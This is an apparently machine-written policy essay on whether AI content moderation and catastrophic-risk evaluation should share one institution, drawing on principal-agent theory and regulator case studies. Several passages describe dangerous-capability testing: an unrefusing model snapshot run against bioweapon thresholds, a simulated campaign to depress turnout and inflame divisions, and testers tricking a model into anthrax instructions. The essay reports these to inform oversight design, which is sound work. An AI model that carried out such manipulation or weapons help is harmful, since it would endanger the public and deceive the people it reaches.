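# Should content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation sit in the same institution?

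## The two jobs and the ways they can be joined

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules on what people may say, show or generate. Online platforms, AI companies and regulators all do it. Catastrophic risk evaluation means testing AI models to find out whether one could help cause mass harm, for example through a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control over the model. Both jobs are called "AI safety", and some governments and companies have given both to one institution. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

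### How one name came to cover both

In late 2023 British officials were using "AI safety" in both a narrow and a broad sense. For the summit they hosted that November at Bletchley Park, they chose two subjects, misuse of models and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing bodies, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. The institute that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched at the summit had a much wider remit, which covered every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the narrow agenda who studies science and technology policy at University College London, told followers he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the summit's declaration, according to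 The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

In the United States the policy writer Dean Ball made the opposite complaint. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball argued that the Biden administration had made the term "AI safety" polarising by stretching it to cover everything from algorithmic bias to human extinction. When Google's Gemini model drew black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could blame "AI safety policy". Ball did not hold this against the American AI Safety Institute, which he wanted the government to keep, fund better and eventually use to test AI capabilities well beyond the catastrophic ones. He said that the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophe, and that he knew of nothing "woke" they had published. By February 2025 Vice President JD Vance was telling a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk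 about AI safety, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and Britain dropped the word "safety" the same week.

### One case through each job

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, that a user posted on Instagram in September 2025. It showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day an automated system at Meta, Instagram's owner, flagged the video as possibly harmful and likely to spread, but did not rank it high enough for human review. A few days later two users reported it for pornography, and nobody reviewed their reports. One of them appealed, but nobody reviewed the appeal either. That user then went to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, and explained that the video impersonated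 a friend without her consent. The Board took up the case on 12 February 2026, about five months after the video was posted, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026).

Meta's specialists reviewed the video only after the Board raised it. They found no violation and restricted it to adults. The Board overruled them and ordered its removal. Both applied the same rule, which bans intimate imagery that is private and non-commercial, shows a person nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and comes with some sign that she did not consent. Meta would have accepted a report from the woman herself as sufficient, but not one from a third party, because strangers could use such reports to take down content that consenting adults had shared. The Board answered that a sexualised AI impersonation is non-consensual by default.

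A chatbot answer follows a similar path, except that it usually has no audience to complain about it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss it, ban the account or pass the case to investigators. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a banned user can appeal by email and regains access if the appeal succeeds.

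Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example of the other job, catastrophic risk evaluation. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's staff tested several snapshots of the model, including an early version without the usual training to refuse, since refusals would have hidden what it could do. They wanted to know whether it passed two thresholds. A model passes the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It passes CB-2 if it could replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

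The evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the warning mark of 0.80. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly at designing DNA fragments that would slip past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies, meeting every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Outside experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic decided to treat the model as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It then released Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters on biology and cybersecurity, and kept Mythos 5.1, with looser filters, for vetted users. Anthropic repeated this arrangement two months later in *Introducing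 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Outside evaluators informed that decision, but Anthropic made it. Government testers don't make such decisions either. The British institute breaks through a model's safeguards and tells the company how, but it has no regulatory power, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) points out. This process has no equivalent to the Instagram user's appeal.

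### How the jobs differ

Moderators handle far more cases than evaluators do. In six months, platforms filed 3.8 billion moderation decisions, or about 21 million a day, with the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a public register under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Software made 43% of them without human involvement. The total overstates how much speech is moderated, since unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most common violations. The British institute's 2025 review, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, counted just over 30 AI systems tested in two years. Moderators therefore have to ration their attention in a way that evaluators do not. In another case before the Oversight Board (2026), six users reported a fake war video that drew more than 700,000 views, and nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board intervened.

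Moderators also find out quickly when they are wrong, at least some of the time. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because people appeal the decisions they think are bad. Outside review is limited too, because in the vast majority of account suspensions the platforms cannot or will not supply the content at issue, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Still, moderators get far more feedback than evaluators do. Testers can see within hours whether a model can complete a hacking exercise, but not whether it would have helped a real attacker kill thousands of people. A year without an attack is consistent with either a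 correct judgement or a lucky one. Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, which can become less informative over time. Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test because a high score may be weak evidence that the designs would work.

Moderators disagree fundamentally about what counts as harm. Meta's specialists and the Board watched the same eight seconds of video and reached opposite conclusions. The law usually doesn't settle the question. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than a legal ban. Nobody disputes that a man-made epidemic would be harmful. Evaluators disagree about facts instead, and they can be just as far apart. When three chemistry experts tested Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague and the third gave it a zero.

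The two jobs need different degrees of secrecy. European law requires platforms to give users reasons for each decision and file those reasons in a public register, because people cannot contest a rule they cannot see. An evaluator who published everything would be giving out instructions for causing serious harm. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of a system that its testers had tricked into giving instructions for making anthrax. Moderators also keep secrets, but mostly to protect users' privacy.

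Finally, the two jobs differ in how much harm one error can do. Most moderation mistakes are small and reversible, which is why 50 million reversals could pass with little notice. Some are serious and permanent. A Pakistani charity told the Oversight Board of women who were targeted with AI-made intimate images and later murdered in so-called honour killings. But even the worst of these errors falls on one person or a few, whereas a wrongly cleared model could in principle contribute to thousands of deaths. An evaluator can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but a moderator who did the same would silence a great many people needlessly.

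### Degrees of joining

The two jobs can be joined in at least four ways, from loosest to tightest. They can come under the same law or ministry, with separate bodies doing each. They can sit in one agency, with one head and one budget but separate units. They can share a unit, where one manager sets priorities for both. Or the same staff can do both, so that a person reviews flagged conversations in the morning and writes weapons tests in the afternoon.

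Governments have joined the two subjects to different degrees. The British institute's 2023 remit put social harms and loss of control in one unit. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology worked on bias and misinformation while the AI Safety Institute inside it studied catastrophic risks, so the two subjects shared an agency but not a unit. Since February 2025 Britain has joined them only at the level of the ministry. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of Parliament's science committee that his department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech through other programmes. These arrangements joined or separated research on the subjects that moderators deal with, and none of the bodies ever took down a post. Joining such research to the testing of weapons risks is a milder step than joining the enforcement of speech rules to it.

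The degrees matter because people can agree on one and disagree on another. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the British change, telling Meyer that it risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. Kyle did not deny that government should address them. In effect, both agreed that the state should do both kinds of work but differed over whether the government's institute should, though another body could meet Birtwistle's concern. Likewise, a person can want one minister to be responsible for both jobs and still think it reckless to let one team do them.

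### Four tests

Four questions help to judge any of these arrangements. Each needs to be asked separately for each job, because the answer can favor an arrangement for one job and count against it for the other.

An institution has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions have good reason to accept its authority to make them. In moderation, those people include the woman in the video and the user who posted it, who can reasonably ask for a published rule and a hearing. In evaluation, they include everyone an attack might reach and the biologist whose honest question a filter blocks, and they have to trust a judgement based partly on secret evidence. A panel of virologists might have legitimate authority over decisions about pathogens but not about political jokes.

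Any arrangement has to give each job staff with the right expertise. The New York Times found that the British institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. They came to study severe risks, and some would probably leave if the job became sorting disputed posts. Moderators need different knowledge, above all of languages and local customs, and security scientists running a unit may not think to hire for it.

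Political exposure is the risk that a dispute over one job will leave the institution with less money, fewer staff or less independence for its other job. The usual fear is that a fight about censorship will shut down the testing of models for weapons risks. But if an agency cleared a model that was then used in an attack, its moderation staff might well lose their budget too.

Mission drift is a lasting shift of effort away from the job an institution was set up to do. Handling 21 million moderation decisions a day could take up the time of any testing team in the same institution. Equally, a director who spends the week on bioweapons may neglect two user reports about an Instagram video.

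### Three borderline cases

AI-made child sexual abuse material is content, and finding it is moderators' work, but it is also a serious crime almost everywhere, which changes its politics. When the British government took freedom of speech off the institute's agenda, it gave the institute a new criminal misuse team and, in the same announcement, named such images as one of the team's subjects. The government grouped the material with other crimes, whereas Anthropic sorts by scale and tests for child safety alongside self-harm and election integrity, apart from its catastrophic thresholds. Anthropic's approach fits the definitions used here better, since the harm, however grave, comes one victim at a time and the caseload is large. Still, the British choice shows that moderation work can sit in a security institute without much controversy when nearly everyone agrees about the harm.

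Mass political persuasion by AI is harder, because it consists of speech and might still be catastrophic. Anthropic has two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. The upper tier requires it to run a deceptive campaign from end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and also to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. The company put a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training to refuse into a simulated social network, and told it in one scenario to depress turnout for a candidate and in the other to inflame social divisions. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for the upper tier. Anthropic nonetheless called the result inconclusive, since the scores were close to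 the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated by another Claude model. That is a fair reason for doubt, though it leaves the question open at the very point where the test should have answered it. (The released versions refused the tasks.)

The UK AI Security Institute also still studies political persuasion. It published a study finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and its first report on trends in AI covers political persuasion alongside biology and cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In June 2026 the institute was still publishing work under the heading "Human Influence". Measuring how well a model persuades is evaluation. Deciding which persuasive messages to take down, and whose, is moderation, which is the part that raises the question of free speech. An institution can measure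 persuasion and leave those decisions to others, although whoever makes them, including companies that write their own rules on persuasion, will want the measurements.

A filter that blocks weapons instructions mixes the two jobs most thoroughly. Like other moderation tools, it reads requests as they arrive, compares them with a policy and stops some of them, including some that are harmless. When Anthropic launched an earlier model in June 2026, its filters passed blocked requests to an older and weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions. A biologist who keeps running into the filter can apply for vetted access, which is something like an appeal. Yet the filter exists only because evaluators concluded that the model might help someone build a weapon,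 and their decision to allow the release depends on it working. Somebody who knows virology has to say which questions are dangerous, somebody who knows moderation has to set the threshold so that students can still do their homework, and the two will have to talk to each other wherever an organisation puts them.

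## What organisation theory predicts

An institution that does both jobs has to divide its staff, money and attention between them, and its overseers can see the results of one much better than the results of the other. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, at first for teachers and salespeople, and later writers applied their analysis to government agencies. This research gives some reason to separate the two jobs, though a weaker one than it first appears, and suggests remedies short of splitting an agency.

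### Workers with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect what it left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The supporters are right in the standard economic model of the time, which gave each worker a single task. When a worker has two tasks, pay also shifts attention from one to the other.

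In their model an employer cannot see effort, only a noisy measure of its results. Say the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills, imperfectly, and cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. The best bonus for each point of measured results is then:

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. Noise lowers the bonus, as it did in older models, but the subtraction in the numerator is new. Much of the argument about joining moderation and evaluation depends on whether C₁₂ is positive or negative. If the tasks compete for the teacher's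 time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, especially when the unmeasured task is more valuable. It can reach zero even when the test is perfectly accurate. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow.

In the simplest version, an hour of work is equally burdensome to the teacher whichever task it goes to. Any bonus then leads the teacher to work only on the measured task, so a flat salary is best. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without extra pay, which seems fair for the British testers who turned down far larger salaries elsewhere.

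An employer who cannot reward a task can still protect it by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why bureaucracies have so many rules. They assume that banning an activity is easier than capping it. An office can ban personal phone calls, for example, but would struggle to limit them to 2% of the working day. By the same reasoning, an agency can bar its evaluators from doing moderation much more easily than it can limit moderation to a tenth of their time. This counts against the tightest form of joining, in which the same staff do both jobs.

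Their model also covers an employer who divides many small tasks between two workers. The employer should give one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all the hardest, so that the first can have strong incentives without neglecting any tasks. The two workers can have the same boss, so the result supports separate units but leaves open whether they need to be in separate agencies. The model also leaves out any benefit from doing two tasks together, which is most of the case for putting content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation in the same institution.

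Some evidence from firms supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics companies, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents in others. The best predictor of the choice was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Companies used employees where measurement was poor, as the model implies. But these salespeople worked for commissions, and government agencies rarely pay anyone by results.

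### From workers to agencies

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law article on American federal agencies, extends the argument from workers to institutions. Congress cannot pay an agency a bonus, but it can summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, cut its budget or narrow its jurisdiction. Agencies therefore have reason to do too much of what Congress can measure and too little of what it cannot when the two conflict. This happens even if officials want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress cannot be sure of that and has to judge them by results.

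Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 and again in 1976, Congress told it to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber. Timber came with numerical quotas, and the Service judged its field staff by whether they met them. Logging kept rising through the late 1970s and 1980s, and the Service was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, a bird that depends on old forest. The case does not isolate the effect of measurement, because members of Congress from timber districts also wanted the logging, and timber sales paid for part of the Service's budget. Biber accepts this, but argues that outside pressure does not fully explain why the Service was so reluctant even to count owls.

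An agency could in principle correct this neglect by finding better measures for the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why it often won't. Agencies pay less than private firms, so they rely on a mission to attract staff, and a narrow mission is easier to promote. The professions an agency hires from also shape its priorities. The Forest Service hired foresters, who had trained to grow timber, and its attitudes changed only as it hired people from other fields.

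Another line of theory concerns how hard officials work rather than what they work on. Few officials earn bonuses, but most care what ministers and future employers think of their ability, a motive that economists call career concerns. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) modelled people who try to influence outsiders' estimates of how productive they will be later. *Part II* (1999), by the same economists, applied the idea to government and found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, a result that Tirole later summed up in *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023) as "grasp all, lose all". Roughly, each added mission brings more luck into an official's overall record, so an extra week's work does less to change anyone's opinion of that official.

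Matters get worse when outsiders cannot tell which mission an agency is pursuing. The head of a joined AI agency whose weapons testing has stalled could point to a good year for handling complaints and say that this had been the priority all along. Dewatripont and colleagues expect overseers to respond by giving such agencies less autonomy. They also find that officials who specialise have stronger incentives. A joined agency could get part of this benefit by giving evaluators their own unit and career path.

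### Does evaluation fit the description?

Biber's prediction applies only when the neglected goal is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. Evaluation meets the first condition, because an overseer can count the models tested and the reports written but not the attacks that evaluation prevented.

But only part of moderation is easy to measure. Biber separates goals that are hard to measure for technical reasons, such as the population of a rare, shy animal, from goals that are hard to measure because people disagree about what counts, such as the beauty of a landscape. Evaluation is hard to measure for the first reason, and the harder part of moderation for the second. Overseers can see how fast a regulator handles complaints and how often it reverses itself, but they will disagree about whether it set the right limits on content. An agency with both jobs would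 therefore be tempted to favour quick moderation over both careful moderation and evaluation. Splitting the agency would solve only part of this problem, because a separate moderation regulator could still choose speed over accuracy, and a separate testing body could still run many easy tests.

The second condition is more doubtful. Once the Forest Service clears a hillside, it is no longer wilderness. The US Food and Drug Administration has to be both quick and careful about the same drug. By contrast, ordering the removal of a video does not make a virology test harder to run. The two AI jobs mostly compete for staff, money and the director's time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that competition is enough to cause neglect. But it is easier to fix than a direct conflict, because more money or reserved staff can settle it, while no budget would let the Forest Service both log a hillside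 and preserve it as wilderness.

Evaluators need more secrecy than moderators do, so a single disclosure policy would suit one of them badly. A testing body without legal powers also needs companies to hand over unreleased models, and they may be less willing if the same agency is fining them over users' posts. These conflicts call for care over records and enforcement powers. Separate units could handle the secrecy problem, but the risk to cooperation is harder to address because the fines would still come from the same agency.

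It is also uncertain which job would suffer. Tirole warns of "mission substitution", in which an agency that receives a new mission without new resources may take resources from its old one, especially if the new mission matters to politicians who can advance its leaders' careers. Moderation, which causes constant public rows, could easily displace testing in this way. But Biber's point about professions suggests that an institute staffed by people who came to study bioweapons might treat moderation as a chore, even though the work is easy to count. Politicians control the budget and would probably prevail in the end, though the foresters held out for a long time.

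### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100 staff and two jobs, and the output of each job is the square root of the number of people on it, so each added person contributes less than the one before. Both jobs matter equally, so true output is the sum of the two. If overseers can fully observe both jobs, the agency splits its staff 50/50 and produces √50 + √50 ≈ 14.14.

Now suppose the overseers see only a third of the value of evaluation. An agency that wants credit will maximise √m + ⅓√e, where m is the number of staff on moderation and e the number on evaluation. It moves staff between the two jobs until an extra person would earn it the same credit in either. This happens when √e is a third of √m, so e is a ninth of m. The agency puts 90 people on moderation and 10 on evaluation, and true output is 9.49 + 3.16 = 12.65. Total output has fallen by 11% and evaluation output by 55%.

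| Arrangement | Moderation staff | Evaluation staff | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, overseers see both jobs fully | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Joined, overseers see a third of evaluation | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Joined, 50 staff ring-fenced for evaluation | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Joined and ring-fenced, after a one-third cut | 33 | 33 | 11.55 |
| Two agencies, after a one-third cut to moderation | 33 | 50 | 12.84 |

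Two separate agencies with 50 staff each would produce 14.14 units of output. If merging them led to a 90/10 staff split, the combined agency would produce 12.65, and it would match the separate agencies only if shared tools and knowledge raised its output by about 12%.

But the legislature can avoid the loss without splitting the agency. If it reserves 50 staff for evaluation, output returns to 14.14, and any benefit from combining the two jobs is additional. In this example, reserving any number between 10 and 90 gives higher output than leaving the choice to the agency, and reserving 30 recovers four-fifths of the loss.

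The loss depends on how much of evaluation's value overseers see. If they see half instead of a third, the agency splits its staff 80/20 and loses only 5%. The loss also depends on the assumption that output grows with the square root of staff. Suppose evaluation needs at least 20 people to cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and achieves nothing with fewer. Then the ten evaluators are wasted, and true output drops to 9.49, a third below what the agency could have achieved. The example also fixes total work at that of 100 people, so it omits the loss of effort that Dewatripont and colleagues predict.

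The ring-fence works only if someone sets it at a sensible level and keeps to it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows what the unmeasured task is worth but cannot check whether the worker is doing it. A legislature in that position has good reason to reserve 50 people for evaluation. Separation doesn't help if the legislature undervalues evaluation. If it believes evaluation is worth a third of its true value, it will reserve ten people in a combined institution, or give a separate testing institute enough money for ten.

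A reserve also protects only the number of evaluators, not their influence. American agencies had to hire environmental specialists after a 1970 law required them to study the effects of their projects, and Biber cites research showing that some agencies put them in isolated units with little say over decisions. Fifty ring-fenced evaluators could have just as little say if the agency's head spends every day on speech disputes.

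### When a dispute reaches the budget

So far the example gives no reason to prefer two agencies to one with a ring-fence, but political exposure might. Tirole discusses central banks that take on climate policy and competition authorities that take on social goals. Legislatures give such bodies independence in return for a limited and clearly specified task, and Tirole argues that a body that takes on political tasks risks losing its independence. In 2015 the European Central Bank came close to cutting off Greece. Tirole suggests that if Greece had then left the euro, the misery that followed could have ended the bank's independence, which it also needs for setting interest rates. This is plausible but hypothetical, and Tirole offers no count of agencies that have lost their independence this way.

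Suppose a dispute over speech leads politicians to cut the budget of the agency responsible for moderation by a third. The ring-fenced agency shrinks from 100 staff to about 67, split evenly between moderation and evaluation, and its output falls from 14.14 to 11.55, a loss of 18%. If two agencies of 50 do the work instead, only the moderation agency loses staff. Their combined output falls to 12.84, a loss of 9%, and evaluation loses nothing. A ring-fence strong enough to keep all 50 evaluators would also protect evaluation, but it would leave 17 people for moderation and reduce total output by 21%.

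This result assumes that politicians cut an agency in proportion to its size. If they instead cut a fixed 17 posts, the joined agency would lose just under 9% of its output, slightly less than the two separate agencies would, because it could spread the loss over both jobs. Proportional cuts are more likely when critics blame a whole agency, as some did with the American cybersecurity agency that took on misinformation work and later faced heavy cuts.

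In the example, a cut is also equally likely under both arrangements. But a joined agency might have more defenders, since some legislators who dislike its speech rules will still want models tested for weapons risks. If their support halved the chance of a cut, the two arrangements would do equally well.

The frequency of such cuts also matters. If one comes every five years and is reversed after a year, a ring-fenced joined agency needs a gain of only about 2% from shared tools to match the separated pair on average, compared with the 12% it needed without a ring-fence. But this average overstates the case for joining, because virologists who lose their jobs may not come back the next year, and restoring the funding cannot undo a dangerous release that a missed evaluation might have prevented.

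### What joining can add

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews research on how governments organise regulators. It finds that combining missions can help an agency share information and avoid duplicated work, but can also make its goals unclear, make it harder to manage and lower staff motivation. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, combining missions is worthwhile when they share enough knowledge to make C₁₂ negative, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier.

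In AI, evaluators and moderators have some knowledge worth sharing. Evaluators have to imagine how attackers will behave, while moderators at an AI company see what people actually ask for and how they disguise it. A trick that gets a model to describe a pathogen may also get it to produce abusive images, so a person who finds one should tell both teams. The filters that block weapons instructions need both kinds of expertise every day. Governments have less to gain, because a regulator of online platforms spends much of its time on posts that people wrote without any AI model, and knowing how to test a model for virology skills would hardly help with those. A 12% gain seems quite possible inside an AI company but unlikely in most ministries.

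Biber explains why some jobs have to stay together. It would be "just plain silly" to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land to four agencies, because each use affects the others. The four would need a coordinator, who would face the same conflicting goals. Moderation and evaluation overlap much less, but they do overlap. If a moderation regulator orders a company to explain to users exactly why its filter blocked a question, the explanation might show an attacker how to get past the filter. Someone has to settle such cases, and two agencies without a common superior may take a long time to do so.

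Separate agencies can also leave gaps. For example, a testing institute could leave AI persuasion to a speech regulator because it involves speech, while the speech regulator leaves it to the institute as a model risk. Agencies' duties can also overlap. Tirole warns that when many bodies pursue one goal, companies have to guess what each will demand, and nobody is clearly accountable for failure. Tirole is arguing against giving climate duties to many agencies, but the argument applies equally to two AI regulators that both claim persuasion. A combined agency avoids disputes over jurisdiction, although its units can still neglect persuasion.

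Joining the two functions also doesn't guarantee that people will share what they know. According to Carrigan and Poole, the distance between offices, the mix of professional backgrounds and the degree to which units use common systems can reinforce an agency's formal structure or undo it. If the joined units never talk, they would have all the political exposure of joining and gain little of the knowledge. Separate agencies might gain most of the knowledge without that exposure by sharing a database and loaning staff.

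### Alternatives to splitting

Biber sets out several ways to protect a neglected goal without dividing an agency. The simplest is for the legislature to take a decision back from the agency. Congress did this in 1964, when it reserved the power to create or abolish wilderness areas after critics complained that the Forest Service favoured timber. For AI, a parliament could fix the share of staff that a combined agency must give to evaluation. It could not sensibly vote on each model, because lawmakers lack the time and knowledge, which is why they delegate such work.

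A legislature can also impose a procedure. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, which led them to hire environmental specialists. By 2002 agencies were writing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber finds the evidence on the law's effects ambiguous. It seems to produce small improvements to projects that agencies have already chosen, and to have more effect where courts or the public apply pressure. A similar law could forbid a joined AI agency to close a review of a model until its evaluators have reported, though the agency might still treat the report as paperwork.

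Another option is to let one agency comment on another's decisions. The legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman called this the model of agencies as lobbyists in a 2005 study, which Biber describes. They looked at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams. The commission was supposed to consider the environment but mostly focused on approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress made it take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. DeShazo and Freeman found that it then attached more environmental conditions to licences, and that this increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. Their statistical analysis did not include the effect of lawsuits, so the courts may have caused some of the increase.

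This arrangement would suit the filter dispute. A speech regulator could still decide what a company must tell its users, but it would first have to hear from the testing institute and answer its objections, in private where necessary. The regulator could then ignore the advice. Biber also notes that agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other openly, so the institute might soon object only to the worst proposals.

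A veto is stronger, but it depends on political support. The White House budget office reviews draft regulations to check that their benefits justify their costs, and between 1998 and 2000 almost 90% of the environmental agency's rules changed during review. The office has this power largely because presidents back it. Another White House body, the Council on Environmental Quality, was supposed to improve environmental performance across the government but achieved far less because presidents gave it less support. A testing institute with a veto over a speech regulator's orders would need a minister willing to take its side each time.

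Congress found a way round this in the Endangered Species Act, which lets private citizens enforce the veto. An agency planning a project must ask the Fish and Wildlife Service whether it would endanger a protected species, and if the agency ignores a finding of danger, almost anyone can sue. Projects are rarely cancelled. In one five-year period, more than 73,000 consultations led to about 130 findings of danger and 18 cancelled projects. But in 1978 the law stopped a nearly finished dam that had cost over $110 million, until Congress exempted it. Biber thinks such a veto is probably the most effective way to make an agency take a second goal seriously, but also a costly one. In Oakland, California, for example, several years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle how the port could dredge the bay to expand.

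Citizens' suits would work better for moderation than for evaluation. A user can see that a post has been removed, read the reason and take the regulator to court. An outsider who suspects that a testing institute has cleared a dangerous model usually cannot see the evidence, and a judge who ordered the evidence released might help the people the tests are meant to stop. Evaluators could instead answer to a small group of outside reviewers with security clearance and the right to report to parliament. Those reviewers would also give overseers a better view of evaluation work. In the example, the agency put only ten people on that work because overseers could not see it well.

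## What happened when other agencies were joined or split

Governments have joined and split regulators for decades, often in a hurry after a disaster, and the results are moderate evidence against joining them. The closest case to AI is Britain's split of its financial regulator in 2013, which supports separation, but less firmly than advocates of separation suggest.

### A comparison of 144 American agencies

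*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard dissertation, compared 144 US federal agencies using scores from a review by George W. Bush's White House that ran from 2002 to 2008. Budget examiners graded nearly every federal programme with input from the agencies. Part of the grade measured, from 0 to 100, whether a programme met its goals. Carrigan averaged this score across each agency's programmes, weighted by funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

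| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulation | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Mixed agencies scored 9 points below the rest on average. Carrigan found a gap of about 9.5 points, or 20% of the average mixed agency's score, both after adjusting for funding and political leaning and when comparing agencies within the same department. But scores varied widely, and the best mixed agency reached 87.

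In Carrigan's data, regulatory programmes inside mixed agencies scored an average of 49.0 and the other programmes 48.2, so both jobs were done about equally badly. Under the multitask model, a joined agency would tend to neglect whichever job its overseers see less well, but these averages show no such pattern. They don't refute the model, because different agencies may neglect different jobs, and examiners could only grade results they could see. But they are a reason not to assume that only evaluation would suffer in a joined AI agency.

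Carrigan used federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008 to test the usual explanation for the gap, which is that staff with several missions lose track of what matters. Staff in mixed agencies were slightly less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, but accounting for this shrank the gap by only about 14%, and by almost nothing when he compared agencies within the same department.

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, argues that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Moderation and evaluation mostly avoid this conflict, since both restrain AI companies. The closest case is an agency that fines a company whose cooperation its testers need. Joining these two jobs should still do less damage than joining a regulator to a body that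 subsidises the industry.

One weakness of the scores is that the Bush White House gave higher marks to more conservative agencies. The gap was about 11 points between agencies as far apart politically as the Labor and Interior departments. Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2011) also examined whether ideological differences affected how officials carried out the reviews. Carrigan adjusts for political leaning, which deals with part of this problem.

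A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the jobs at random. Congress may give one agency several jobs because they are hard to separate, and such jobs might go badly under any arrangement. Carrigan accepts that this complexity may explain the low scores, yet elsewhere he writes as if separating the jobs would raise the scores by 20%, which the comparison cannot show.

### The agency that leased the seabed and inspected the rigs

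Carrigan also argues that combining functions in one agency can work better than splitting them, because the daily tasks behind two goals may depend on each other even when the goals conflict. His main example is the Minerals Management Service, an agency of about 1,600 people in the US Interior Department. It leased offshore land to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue.

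The Interior Department created the Service in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had neglected revenue collection and failed to coordinate offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management. The department therefore separated revenue collection into its own division, and it combined leasing and safety regulation in another so that their staff would cooperate.

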